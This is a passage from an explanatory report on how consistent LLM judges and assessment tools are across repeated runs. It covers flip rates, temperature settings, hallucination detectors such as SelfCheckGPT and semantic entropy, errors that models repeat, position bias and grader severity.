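The low figures for fluency may also come partly from alpha's correction for chance. If nearly all the summaries read smoothly, a judge will give nearly all of them a 4 or a 5, and a few switches between the two are enough to pull alpha towards zero. Separating the two explanations would require the raw share of matching ratings and the distribution of scores alongside each alpha.

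Answer format also matters, because asking a judge to pick a winner can make a tiny difference look like a firm verdict. Yagubyan's judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 10 and also chose the better answer in each pair. The average gap between the paired answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, both smaller than the typical variation of about 0.6 points when a judge scored the same answer again. So the scores gave little reason to prefer either answer. When asked "Which response is better?", the judges still tended to name a winner, but often named a different one on the next run.

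### Legal questions

A test of legal tasks showed the largest contrast between formats. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) is a researcher's summary of about 12,000 test runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each task ran 1,000 times under settings meant to make the outputs as consistent as possible. Differences in wording didn't count, so "No" and "Unenforceable" were the same answer to a question about a contract clause. The ranges below run from the least to the most consistent model.

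| Task | Consistency, complex version | Consistency, simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions like those in a bar exam | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying legal principles to new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Finding and citing relevant authorities | below 26% | 21–75% |

In the article's headline result, the best model reached only 57% consistency on complex tasks. That figure means little without the table, which shows that the same models were almost perfectly stable on multiple-choice questions and very unstable on research. A law firm would get a very different impression of its tool depending on which type of task it tested.

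Two outputs counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched, so the low figures also don't mean that the legal conclusion changed most of the time. Shergadwala's judges, who gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time but changed their justifications, would have scored badly by this standard. The article also gives no formula for its percentages, so they can't be compared directly with a flip rate.

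Length alone could account for part of the pattern, since the simpler versions of the tasks had fewer and shorter subtasks. If an answer has eight parts, and each independently comes out in its usual form in 90% of runs, all eight will do so in only 43% of runs (0.9⁸). A list of cited cases has many parts, while a multiple-choice answer has one. The article recommends splitting long queries into several short ones for this reason. Splitting should make each output steadier, but a user who needs all eight parts still has to combine them, and two complete sets of answers might be about as likely to differ as before.

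However, verdicts do change on hard legal questions. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 questions from real court cases. Each question gives the facts and the competing arguments and asks which of two parties should win. Three leading models of 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, changed their answers about who should win when they received exactly the same question again.

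### Setting the temperature to zero

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found unstable answers even with the temperature set to 0. According to the other studies, this setting reduces the variation from a hosted service but doesn't eliminate it.

In Yagubyan's test, setting the temperature to 0 cut the mean flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still gave varying verdicts on seven of the 29 pairs, one of which had a flip rate of 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and request batching on the provider's side. But the temperature-0 runs seem to have repeated the main comparison, including its shuffled order. If so, we would expect a flip rate of 50% from a judge that always prefers the same position, and some of the remaining flips may be due to position bias rather than the servers.

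Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can turn sampling off and get the same output every time. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried this on SummaC and concluded that it makes the judges less accurate, but their evidence is weak. Compared with the average of ordinary single runs, accuracy against the human labels fell by 0.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1, 0.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.2 for Qwen 3, and none of these drops is larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs of the same judge. Taking the majority verdict of three ordinary runs had a larger effect, raising accuracy by 2.3, 2.5 and 1.2 points. Adding worked examples to the prompt, or asking for step-by-step reasoning, did not make the judges more reliable.

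### Steady averages and changing verdicts

A tool's average result can stay nearly the same from run to run while many of its individual verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. On SummaC, Llama 3.1 had an alpha of only 0.326, yet the standard deviation of its overall accuracy between runs was about 2 points.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a benchmark that Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing company, built to help public bodies choose an LLM. The benchmark compares 39 models, and GPT-4o Mini judges several of its criteria at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. To test the judge's stability, the researchers had it score 200 items per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average score ranged in width from 0.009 (for factual correctness) to 0.021, on a scale from 0 to 1.

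Averaging explains why these intervals are so narrow. The judge's score for a single item varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.05. If those variations are independent, the average over 200 items has a standard deviation of only

0.05 / √200 ≈ 0.0035

and a 95% interval about 0.014 wide, which is in the middle of the measured range.

The judge's scores are stable enough to separate weak models from strong ones, since the 39 models' overall scores for summarization ranged from 0.46 to 0.78. But the average gap between neighbours in that ranking is only 0.008, and for question answering it is under 0.006, so two neighbours could swap places just because the judge ran again. The overall scores combine several measures, so comparing these gaps with the variation between runs is rough. Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers. They also found that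 scores for the same item varied two to four times as much between three judge models as between runs of one.

The other example of a steady average comes from *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), which tested ChatGPT on 719 hypotheses from articles in nine marketing and management journals. A typical hypothesis predicts that one thing affects another, for example that some type of advertising increases spending. The researchers asked ChatGPT whether each hypothesis was true or false and compared its answer with what the article had found. They sent the identical prompt ten times per hypothesis, in mid-2024 with GPT-3.5 and again in mid-2025 with GPT-5 mini. The prompt contained only the hypothesis, so this was like running the fact-checker with no passages.

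GPT-5 mini's accuracy was about 80%, and across the ten repetitions it stayed between 78% and 81%. Someone who looked only at those ten averages would have thought the tool very stable. The results for individual hypotheses show more movement:

| Ten identical prompts | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
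| Some right and some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |

The last row follows from the other two. In 2025, about 95 of the 719 hypotheses received both "true" and "false" answers. In *AI gets a D*, Washington State University's press release about the study, Cicek describes several cases with five of each, the most inconsistent result possible with two labels.

Press coverage made the inconsistency look worse than it was. In *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts*, an article for the news site PsyPost, Petrova (2026) wrote that the program gave identical answers in all ten attempts for only 73% of the statements. But 73% is the share that GPT-5 mini got right every time. It also gave identical answers to the 13.9% that it got wrong every time, so the share with identical answers was 86.8%, the consistency figure that Cicek and colleagues report. They may have encouraged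 the mistake in their abstract, where they call consistency poor and support this with the share of hypotheses that received at least one wrong answer. That share includes errors that were consistent, since the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times for half of those hypotheses.

### Models from 2026

AI models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o-mini, and there is less evidence on whether newer ones still vary. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, tested recent models on contracts. Each model was given a full contract and a statement about it, and had to classify whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention the matter. These are essentially the fact-checker's three labels.

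They tested four of the models on 30 statements, each about a different contract. For each statement, they sent a model the same request twelve times. They also sent twelve requests that varied in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as which other statements about the contract were visible and the order in which the model had to list its labels. The numbers below are how many of the 30 statements got the same label all twelve times.

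| Model | Identical requests | Varied requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

Jev picks from a fixed list of choices instead of writing out text, which may be why it varied so little. The other three systems are general LLMs. Two were almost perfectly stable on identical requests, but GPT-5.6 Terra kept the same label throughout on only 80% of the statements, so a newer model isn't necessarily stable. The older GPT-5 mini scored higher, at 86.8% over ten runs, although the tasks differ too much to say which model is more stable in general.

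With only thirty items, even Gemini 3.5 Flash's perfect result is compatible with nearly 10% of such statements getting varying labels. The statements also come from a dataset with expected answers, and a contract often states plainly whether someone may copy a document. The judges in the MT-Bench tests had a less definite question to answer. These results don't show that Gemini 3.5 Flash would be equally stable when choosing between two good essays.

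In an earlier part of the same study, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer and more capable model, using only varied requests. Astra gave the same label in all twelve responses on 28 of 30 statements, as did Jev. They did not test Astra on identical requests, but it would probably have done at least as well, since those remove one source of variation.

Claude Sonnet 5's fall from 29 to 23 shows how much a tester can overstate rerun noise by rearranging the requests. A tester can also easily make the reverse mistake and attribute rerun noise to a change in the request. When Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Terra's answers under two forms of request, seven of 90 paired answers changed. But those seven changes involved only five statements, and Terra had also changed its label on all five when the request stayed the same. In another comparison, the smaller Qwen 3.5 4B changed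 nine answers across six statements, and its answers to all six also varied when the request stayed the same.

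## What does disagreement between runs signal?

Many hallucination detectors treat disagreement between runs as a sign that a model is making something up. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many mentions of the footballer gives "footballer" a high probability as the next word and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", no profession stands out, so the probability spreads over many words, and the one the model samples is likely to be false. Repeated runs should therefore contradict each other about Smith but not about Messi.

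The same reasoning applies to a fact the model has just read. If the fact-checker uses passage 7, it should give 19 March 1932 as the bridge's opening date in every run. If it overlooks the passage and makes up a plausible date, two runs are unlikely to give the same one because there are many to choose from.

According to this argument, invention leads to disagreement between runs. Inferring invention from disagreement works only if disagreement rarely has other causes. That is a reasonable assumption for questions about when a bridge opened, but a poor one for essay grades.

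### Two detectors built on the argument

SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, checks a long answer sentence by sentence:

1. The model writes a main answer at temperature 0, then 20 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1.
2. For each sentence of the main answer, an LLM reads the 20 samples one at a time and answers yes or no to whether the sample supports the sentence.
3. Each "yes" counts as 0, each "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average.

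If 18 of 20 samples do not support a sentence and the other two do, the score is 0.9, which suggests that the model invented the sentence.

Short answers raise a different problem, because two runs can use different words and mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 1.36 bits, but over the two meanings it is 0.47 bits. The paper calls the entropy over meanings semantic entropy. Two answers share a meaning if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a small language model trained to recognize implication makes the comparison.

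For example, suppose that a model answers the question "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?" ten times without any passages. Seven answers say 1932 in various wordings, two say 1930 and one says 1935. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.16 bits

The maximum entropy for ten answers is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, when all ten mean different things. This calculation uses only the number of answers in each group, whereas the original method uses the probabilities the model assigned to them. Farquhar and colleagues proposed the counting version for models that don't reveal their probabilities, and found that it performed about as well.

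The grouping step can cause false alarms. In one example, a model said in some runs that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service on 1 October 1998, and in another run gave only the year. These answers are compatible, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

### How well the detectors work

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people. Annotators checked all 1,908 sentences and found errors in about 73% of them. The researchers scored SelfCheckGPT, their error detector, by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that are wrong as the threshold for flagging loosens. It scored 93.4%, but flagging at random would have scored 73.0% because so many sentences were wrong.

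In a harder test, the researchers excluded passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely and tried to detect wholly invented sentences in the rest. SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2%, against 29.7% for random flagging. When the researchers replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the score rose to 65.3%. The same change had made almost no difference in the easier test. An assessment tool's rationale probably resembles the passages in the harder test, with an occasional invention among accurate statements. For such text, comparing samples is a weaker substitute for checking a source.

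Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on a model with 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 trivia questions and about 8,000 questions about passages the model could read. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | Trivia, no passage | Questions about a passage |
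|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51% | 82% |
| Average number of meanings in ten answers, when right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of meanings in ten answers, when wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The right-hand column is closer to what an assessment tool does, and the gap between right and wrong answers is much smaller there. Wrongly answered questions averaged 1.77 distinct meanings across ten answers. Since the minimum is one, all ten answers must have meant the same thing on at least 23% of those questions. Answers to some correctly answered questions also varied in meaning, but by the same arithmetic this happened on at most 27% of them.

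Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger test, with 30 combinations of model and task. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. They withheld the source passages even where the dataset supplied them, because models that could read the passages made too few errors to study. The best-known evidence for this method comes from models that answered from what they had learned in training, so it may not apply to tools that read their evidence.

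A later study, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), separated errors that vary between samples from errors that repeat. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors, but did about as well as guessing, or worse, on the repeated ones. The high AUROC is unsurprising because the researchers selected those errors for their variation. It stays below 1 because correct answers also vary, sometimes more than the errors do.

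Ganesh and colleagues claim that hallucination detectors detect consistency, not correctness. They tested four detectors on three benchmarks. In eleven of the twelve combinations, average scores differed significantly (*p* < 0.05) between answers that stayed the same when the prompt changed and answers that didn't. They differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers in only six. So the detectors tracked consistency more closely, but "not correctness" is too strong when scores also differed by correctness in half of the combinations. The study also doesn't test sampling directly, because its adaptation of SelfCheckGPT asks the model whether an answer is correct instead of comparing the answer with other samples.

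### Labels hide some inventions

Two runs that invent a verdict will often agree by chance, which rarely happens with invented dates. If a tool picks evenly at random among "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", two runs will agree a third of the time and three runs a ninth of the time. Ten runs will almost never all agree, so more runs would expose this tool. More runs help less with a tool that nearly always returns the same label, because its runs mostly agree regardless of the input.

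Matching labels can also hide contradictory rationales, as they did when Shergadwala's judges justified the same "yes" with different word counts. The fact-checker might return "refuted" in two runs, once after misreading the passage about tolls and concluding that the bridge opened in 1934, and once after making up a passage that gives 1930.

SelfCheckGPT can check each sentence of one run's rationale against the rationales from the other runs. Its yes-or-no version penalizes a sentence if the other rationales don't mention the point, which is a drawback here because two sound rationales may rely on different evidence. Manakul and colleagues also tested a version that checks only for contradictions. It was nearly as accurate on their passages (92.5% against 93.4%) and seems better suited to rationales.

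Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy for longer text by splitting the text into single claims. For each claim, an LLM writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model then answers each question three more times. For the fact-checker, the questions could be "What opening date do the passages give?" and "Which passage gives it?" If the answers to the second question differ, the citation is unstable.

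### Disagreement without invention

Comparing rationales can also show that no run made anything up. In the borderline version of the bridge item, passage 7 says only that builders finished the bridge early in 1932. Six runs might return "supported" and four "not enough information", while all ten rationales quote the passage accurately. In that case, the runs differ only in how much evidence counts as enough. An essay that falls between a 3 and a 4 can split the runs in the same way.

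Sometimes the instructions leave the standard open. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) note in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that people can reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is helpful, and that whether a remark is toxic may depend on the cultural context. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so a person or an LLM may find more than one rating reasonable.

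If a rater may give only one rating, indeterminacy turns into disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues describe the ratings that an item receives as

*O* = *F* (*E* *θ*)

where *θ* is how often careful raters would accept each possible set of ratings, *E* adds the effect of slips, and *F* describes how raters choose when they accept more than one. They developed this for human raters, but the same reasoning works for repeated runs of an LLM judge.

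A judge can give different answers across runs without contradicting itself. Suppose a judge applies a yes-or-no criterion and always gives an answer it finds acceptable. In 20% of runs it accepts only "yes", and in the other 80% it accepts either answer. If it picks evenly when both are acceptable, it will return "yes" in 60% of runs and "no" in 40%. A judge that accepts only "yes" in 60% of runs and only "no" in 40% would produce the same split, even though it is contradicting itself.

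The tester can tell these two judges apart by asking each to list every rating that would be reasonable. The judge that usually accepts both answers will usually list both, while the other will keep switching between "yes" and "no". Adding a "maybe" option also works if the instructions say to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. The fact-checker's "not enough information" doesn't work as a "maybe", because it is a definite verdict about what the passages establish.

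When a judge scores a single answer with no reference answer for comparison, some of the variation between runs probably occurs because more than one score is reasonable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that at least one in five such ratings differed from the judge's most frequent score, but that rate doesn't show how many of the differing ratings were unreasonable.

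Semantic entropy doesn't separate these cases either. If a user asks for the name of an Australian city, a model may answer "Perth" in one run and "Hobart" in the next, so the entropy is high although both answers are right. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from missing information epistemic, and uncertainty that belongs to the question or the data aleatoric. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge, but say their analysis doesn't distinguish the two kinds. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) treats semantic entropy as an estimate of the aleatoric kind.

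### Answers that depend on the prompt

If the tester has reworded or rearranged the prompt between runs, the disagreement may come from that. Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, asking each question with 10 to 50 versions of the prompt. The versions differed in wording, the order of the answer options, or the choice or order of worked examples. They call it prompt multiplicity when versions of a prompt have similar overall accuracy but produce different answers to individual questions.

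For each question, they measure the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt get the same answer. If this is at least 0.8, the question counts as prompt-agnostic, and a wrong answer to it is a persistent error. With 20 versions and two competing answers, at least 18 versions must get the same answer to meet the threshold. The researchers call questions below the threshold prompt-sensitive and classify them as randomness, even if the model gets them right under the standard prompt.

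The table gives the results for two models on Med-HALT (medical questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

| Benchmark and model | Average accuracy | Questions whose answer changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Med-HALT, Llama 2 (13B, Chat) | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Med-HALT, Llama 3 (8B, Instruct) | 34.6% | 31.0% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 2 (13B, Chat) | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3 (8B, Instruct) | 39.3% | 17.1% |

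On Med-HALT, the two models were about equally accurate, but Llama 2 changed its answer on nearly twice as many questions. Its accuracy varied little between versions of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, so the accuracy figures alone did not show how often its answers changed.

Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent, as might be expected if the models had learned popular myths from their training data. A much larger share of the errors on Med-HALT were random. The type of edit might explain some of this difference. The researchers shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT, but on TruthfulQA they shuffled the worked examples before the question. The number of prompt versions doesn't explain the difference, because more versions give an answer more chances to change, and TruthfulQA had 50 while Med-HALT had only 20.

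On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 mostly switched answers when the question needed clarification or when an unusual answer such as "I have no comment" was involved. On Med-HALT, it mostly switched between different numbers, which looks like guessing. Switching on an unclear question looks more like indeterminacy.

A repeated-input test would have missed nearly all of this variation. The researchers took each model's choice from the probabilities it assigned to the options, without random sampling, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer every time.

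The prompt can also affect a search made before the answer. When Ganesh and colleagues let the models retrieve documents, accuracy improved, but rewording a question could change which documents the models retrieved. Some errors that had been persistent then became random.

### How much suspicion a disagreement justifies

Pinhanez and colleagues provide more direct evidence on how often unstable answers are wrong, since they repeated identical prompts. Each model answered each four-option general-knowledge question ten times. A question was stable if at least nine runs agreed. An unstable question counted as right if the correct option was the most common answer or tied for it. The table's figures are calculated from their rounded percentages.

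| Model and temperature | Unstable questions | Wrong, among unstable | Wrong, among stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B, Instruct), 0.3 | 21% | about 67% | 27% |
| Llama 3 (8B, Instruct), 1.0 | 50% | about 58% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B), 0.3 | 2% | roughly half | 19% |

At a temperature of 0.3, the smaller model was more than twice as likely to be wrong when its answers were unstable. Instability is therefore a useful warning, but the most common answer was still right for about a third of the unstable questions. At a temperature of 1, half of all the questions were unstable, and the most common answer was right for a larger share of them. Some of that disagreement came from the temperature setting, so it reveals little about gaps in the model's knowledge. A very low temperature also works poorly, because it suppresses the variation that the detectors rely on. Kuhn and colleagues got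 their best results on trivia questions at a temperature of 0.5.

Each of these exam questions has one correct option. Where several ratings are defensible, as with many essays, a smaller share of disagreements will probably be errors. The larger model's answers differed between runs on so few questions that checking for disagreement could have found only a small part of its errors.

If two runs on the same claim and passages return "supported" and "refuted", and only one verdict can be correct, then at least one run is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which, and the majority verdict may be wrong. A confabulation, narrowly defined, is both arbitrary and wrong. The reruns show that the verdict is arbitrary, but someone has to read the passages to find out whether it is wrong.

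Disagreement between runs is a good reason to review the item, starting with the rationales. If a rationale attributes a date to a passage that doesn't contain it, the tool made something up in that run. If every rationale quotes the same passage correctly and they differ only on whether it is enough, the instructions need a clearer standard. If both sides look sound, several people should assess the item independently, and if they also disagree, it may not have a single correct verdict. Until someone has done this, evaluators should list the item for review rather than count it as a hallucination.

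## Why can a stable assessment still be wrong?

Reviewing only the items on which runs disagree would save a lot of work, but it would miss any error the tool makes in every run. Whether it is safe depends on how many of the tool's errors repeat.

### How many errors get through

Suppose, using invented counts, that a tool makes 1,000 assessments and 100 are wrong. The tester runs every item several times and flags those whose verdict varies.

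| | Verdict varies | Verdict is stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right | 72 | 828 | 900 |
| Total | 132 | 868 | 1,000 |

The check flags 132 items, and 60 of them (45%) are wrong. A reviewer who reads only those items finds the 60 errors with about an eighth of the work of reading everything, but misses the 40 errors that the check passes. A stable verdict, meaning one that is the same in every run, has a 4.6% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for all verdicts.

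If *e* is the tool's error rate, *s* the share of wrong verdicts that vary and *f* the share of right verdicts that vary, then

P(wrong | stable) = *e*(1 − *s*) / [*e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

Here *e* is 0.1, *s* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.08. The result depends heavily on *s*, which a tester can't learn from reruns alone. If every error repeated, *s* would be 0, and the 928 stable verdicts would include all 100 errors. Their error rate would be 10.8%, so stable verdicts would be slightly more likely to be wrong than verdicts overall.

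### Errors that a model repeats

Tan and colleagues measured how often errors repeat on trivia and science questions. For each question, they took one answer at temperature 0 and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

They did this with nine models from two families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the bigger models' errors. Cicek and colleagues' results for ChatGPT fit this pattern, since the newer and older models got the same share of hypotheses wrong all ten times.

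Suppose a better model in the invented example makes only 20 varying errors instead of 60, but still makes 40 that repeat. If 8% of its correct verdicts still vary, the check flags about 95 items, of which only 21% are wrong. The reviewer finds fewer errors per hour, and the check still misses the 40 repeated errors.

Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends partly on the temperature setting. Suppose a model is choosing between one wrong answer and one right answer, each a single token, and the wrong one has a probability of 95% at temperature 0.5. If the test draws 15 samples, all of them will be wrong about 46% of the time. At temperature 1, the wrong answer has a probability of 81%, and all 15 samples will be wrong only about 5% of the time. A rerun test at a low temperature can therefore miss errors that would show up as varying answers at a higher one.

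Tan and colleagues then tested how well four kinds of detector separate each type of error from correct answers. The ranges below are AUROCs across four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, the spread of meanings across samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the tokens in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
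| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy does worst on self-consistent errors, but part of that failure follows from the definition, because the researchers selected these errors for having no variation. Suppose that all of these errors get an entropy of zero, while a share *v* of the correct answers varies. An error can then never score higher than a correct answer, and it ties with the correct answers that don't vary. Ties count as half, so

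AUROC = (1 − *v*) / 2

which can't exceed 0.5. The lowest measured value, 0.36, is what this formula gives if about 27% of the correct answers vary. Some measured values are a little above 0.5, presumably because the detector used its own ten samples, and a few of those did vary.

The probe's results are more informative because a probe doesn't compare samples. It also did worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that these errors look more like correct answers inside the model too. When the researchers trained the probe on one set of questions and tested it on the other, its AUROC on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79. That is still much better than guessing, so the model's internal states contain some sign of the error.

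All of these models date from 2024, and the four in the detector comparison are small (7 to 14 billion parameters), so the trend with size may not continue in 2026 models. Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from a later stage of training.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that consistency can accompany error. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured whether models apply the same concept in the same way across related prompts. In a medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after the analysis controlled for benchmark performance. However, the study compared responses to different prompts, so it doesn't show what would happen with identical ones.

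### A detector for stubborn errors

In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) call confident, repeated errors "stubborn hallucinations" and propose a way to detect them. They reason that a model learns most true facts from many different contexts, so small disturbances should hardly affect those facts. A stubborn error may instead come from memorizing a few noisy examples. The model is equally confident in both cases, but small disturbances should affect the memorized error more.

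They look for this brittleness in four steps:

1. The model answers a question, and a separate program picks out the named entity in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan".
2. The software computes the gradient *g*, which describes how the parameters in the model's last block would have to change to make that name more likely.
3. It adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question inside the model, then computes the gradient again as *g′*.
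4. It calculates the score *S* = ‖*g*‖ × (1 − cos(*g*, *g′*)).

The score is high when the first gradient is large and the noise changes its direction. For a well-supported fact, the gradient should be small and keep its direction, so the score should be close to zero.

Their test is fairer to semantic entropy than Tan and colleagues' was. They drew five answers per question at temperature 1 and kept only the questions with highly consistent answers, whether right or wrong. On this subset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, and the new score had one of 0.70 to 0.78. Five samples is a weak filter, though, since five matching answers are compatible with a model that answers differently as often as 45% of the time.

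The improvement is also uneven. The researchers tested two small, old models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on three sets of questions. In four of the six combinations, the new score beat the best competing method by less than 0.03. It had a clear lead of about 0.12 only on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

This method wouldn't help most people who use an assessment tool. It requires the model's gradients, which companies that rent out their models don't provide. It also works on named entities, and a verdict such as "refuted" doesn't contain one. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag rare but true facts, because a model may have memorized those from a few examples too. It also seems likely to miss popular myths, because a model trained on thousands of repetitions of a myth would presumably give answers as stable as it gives for a fact.

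### Judges with a steady bias

A tool can also repeat an error because something irrelevant affects its verdicts in the same way every time. For example, an LLM judge that always prefers the first of two answers it reads, regardless of their content, gives the same verdict in every run and so gets a perfect result on a repeated-input test.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, looked for judges of this kind among 21 models from nine providers. They collected about 541,000 judgments at temperature 0, with caching turned off for the reruns. To measure position bias, they showed the judge every pair of answers in both orders and calculated

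position bias = |P(the answer in position A wins) − 0.5|

Each answer appears once in each position, so an unbiased judge should score about 0, and a judge that always picks the same position scores 0.5.

Two of the judges were very steady but clearly biased. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, which means one position won about 69% of the time, excluding ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

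The researchers call this a paradox and describe the most reproducible judges as among the least valid. That fits Qwen 3 8B, the steadiest judge, which had the third-lowest agreement with JudgeBench, a benchmark of items with objectively correct answers. It doesn't fit Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked 12th of 21. Only two of the 16 judges with both measurements combined high reliability with a position bias above 0.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, had a reliability of 0.977 and a bias of 0.038. So steadiness doesn't cause position bias or rule it out.

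A judge can also have a low average bias and still be sensitive to position, because favoring the first answer on some items cancels out favoring the second on others. Llama 3.3 70B had a position bias of 0.057 on MT-Bench, the collection of chatbot conversations. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 7.7% of items there, and on 25.3% of the harder items in JudgeBench. A tester should therefore report both the average bias and the share of individual verdicts that change after a swap. If a verdict changes and the two answers aren't equally good, the judge was wrong in at least one of the two orders, even if it gave the same verdict each time it saw that order.

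### Harsh and lenient graders

Essay graders can have a similar problem with severity, which is how harshly a grader marks compared with other graders. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) studied severity and published the study plan before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Twelve LLM judges scored 2,377 essays, each at least three times at temperature 0.7. Of these essays, 1,400 were in English and 977 were Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000.

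On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human scores on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below, an average difference of 219 points on the same essays. Their correlations with the human scores were nearly the same (0.50 and 0.53), because a correlation doesn't change when a grader takes the same number of points off every essay.

Averaging several runs doesn't remove severity. If a judge's typical score for an essay is wrong by *b*, and single runs vary around that score with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error of an average of *N* runs is

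*b*² + σ² / *N*

Averaging more runs reduces only the error caused by variation between runs, so, as Sunkavalli puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate." Across the panel, the standard deviation between runs was about 43 points. If a judge with that much variation marks every essay 189 points too low on average, its typical error is 194 points with one run and 189 with a hundred.

Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge, and one judge then gave the same scores every time. But no judge's average severity moved by more than 9 points. A vendor could therefore make a grader look much more reliable by changing one setting, with almost no effect on students' marks.

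The human scores on the Portuguese essays are an imperfect standard because they come from websites that mark practice essays, and the dataset has only one set of scores per essay. The English essays provide a better standard because two trained people marked each one. Their average scores differed by no more than 1% of the scale, whereas the averages of the most severe and most lenient LLM judges differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of a large panel with a single pair exaggerates the contrast, but even on a matched measure, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the LLM judges as between the human markers. On three of the four sets of English essays, the best LLM judge was less accurate than a second trained person.

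Human scores can correct part of the error. Sunkavalli measured each judge's average offset from the human scores on 100 essays and subtracted it from that judge's scores on other essays. The typical error, averaged over the judges, fell from 191 points to 160. The remaining error was large because the judges also disagreed with the human scores on individual essays.

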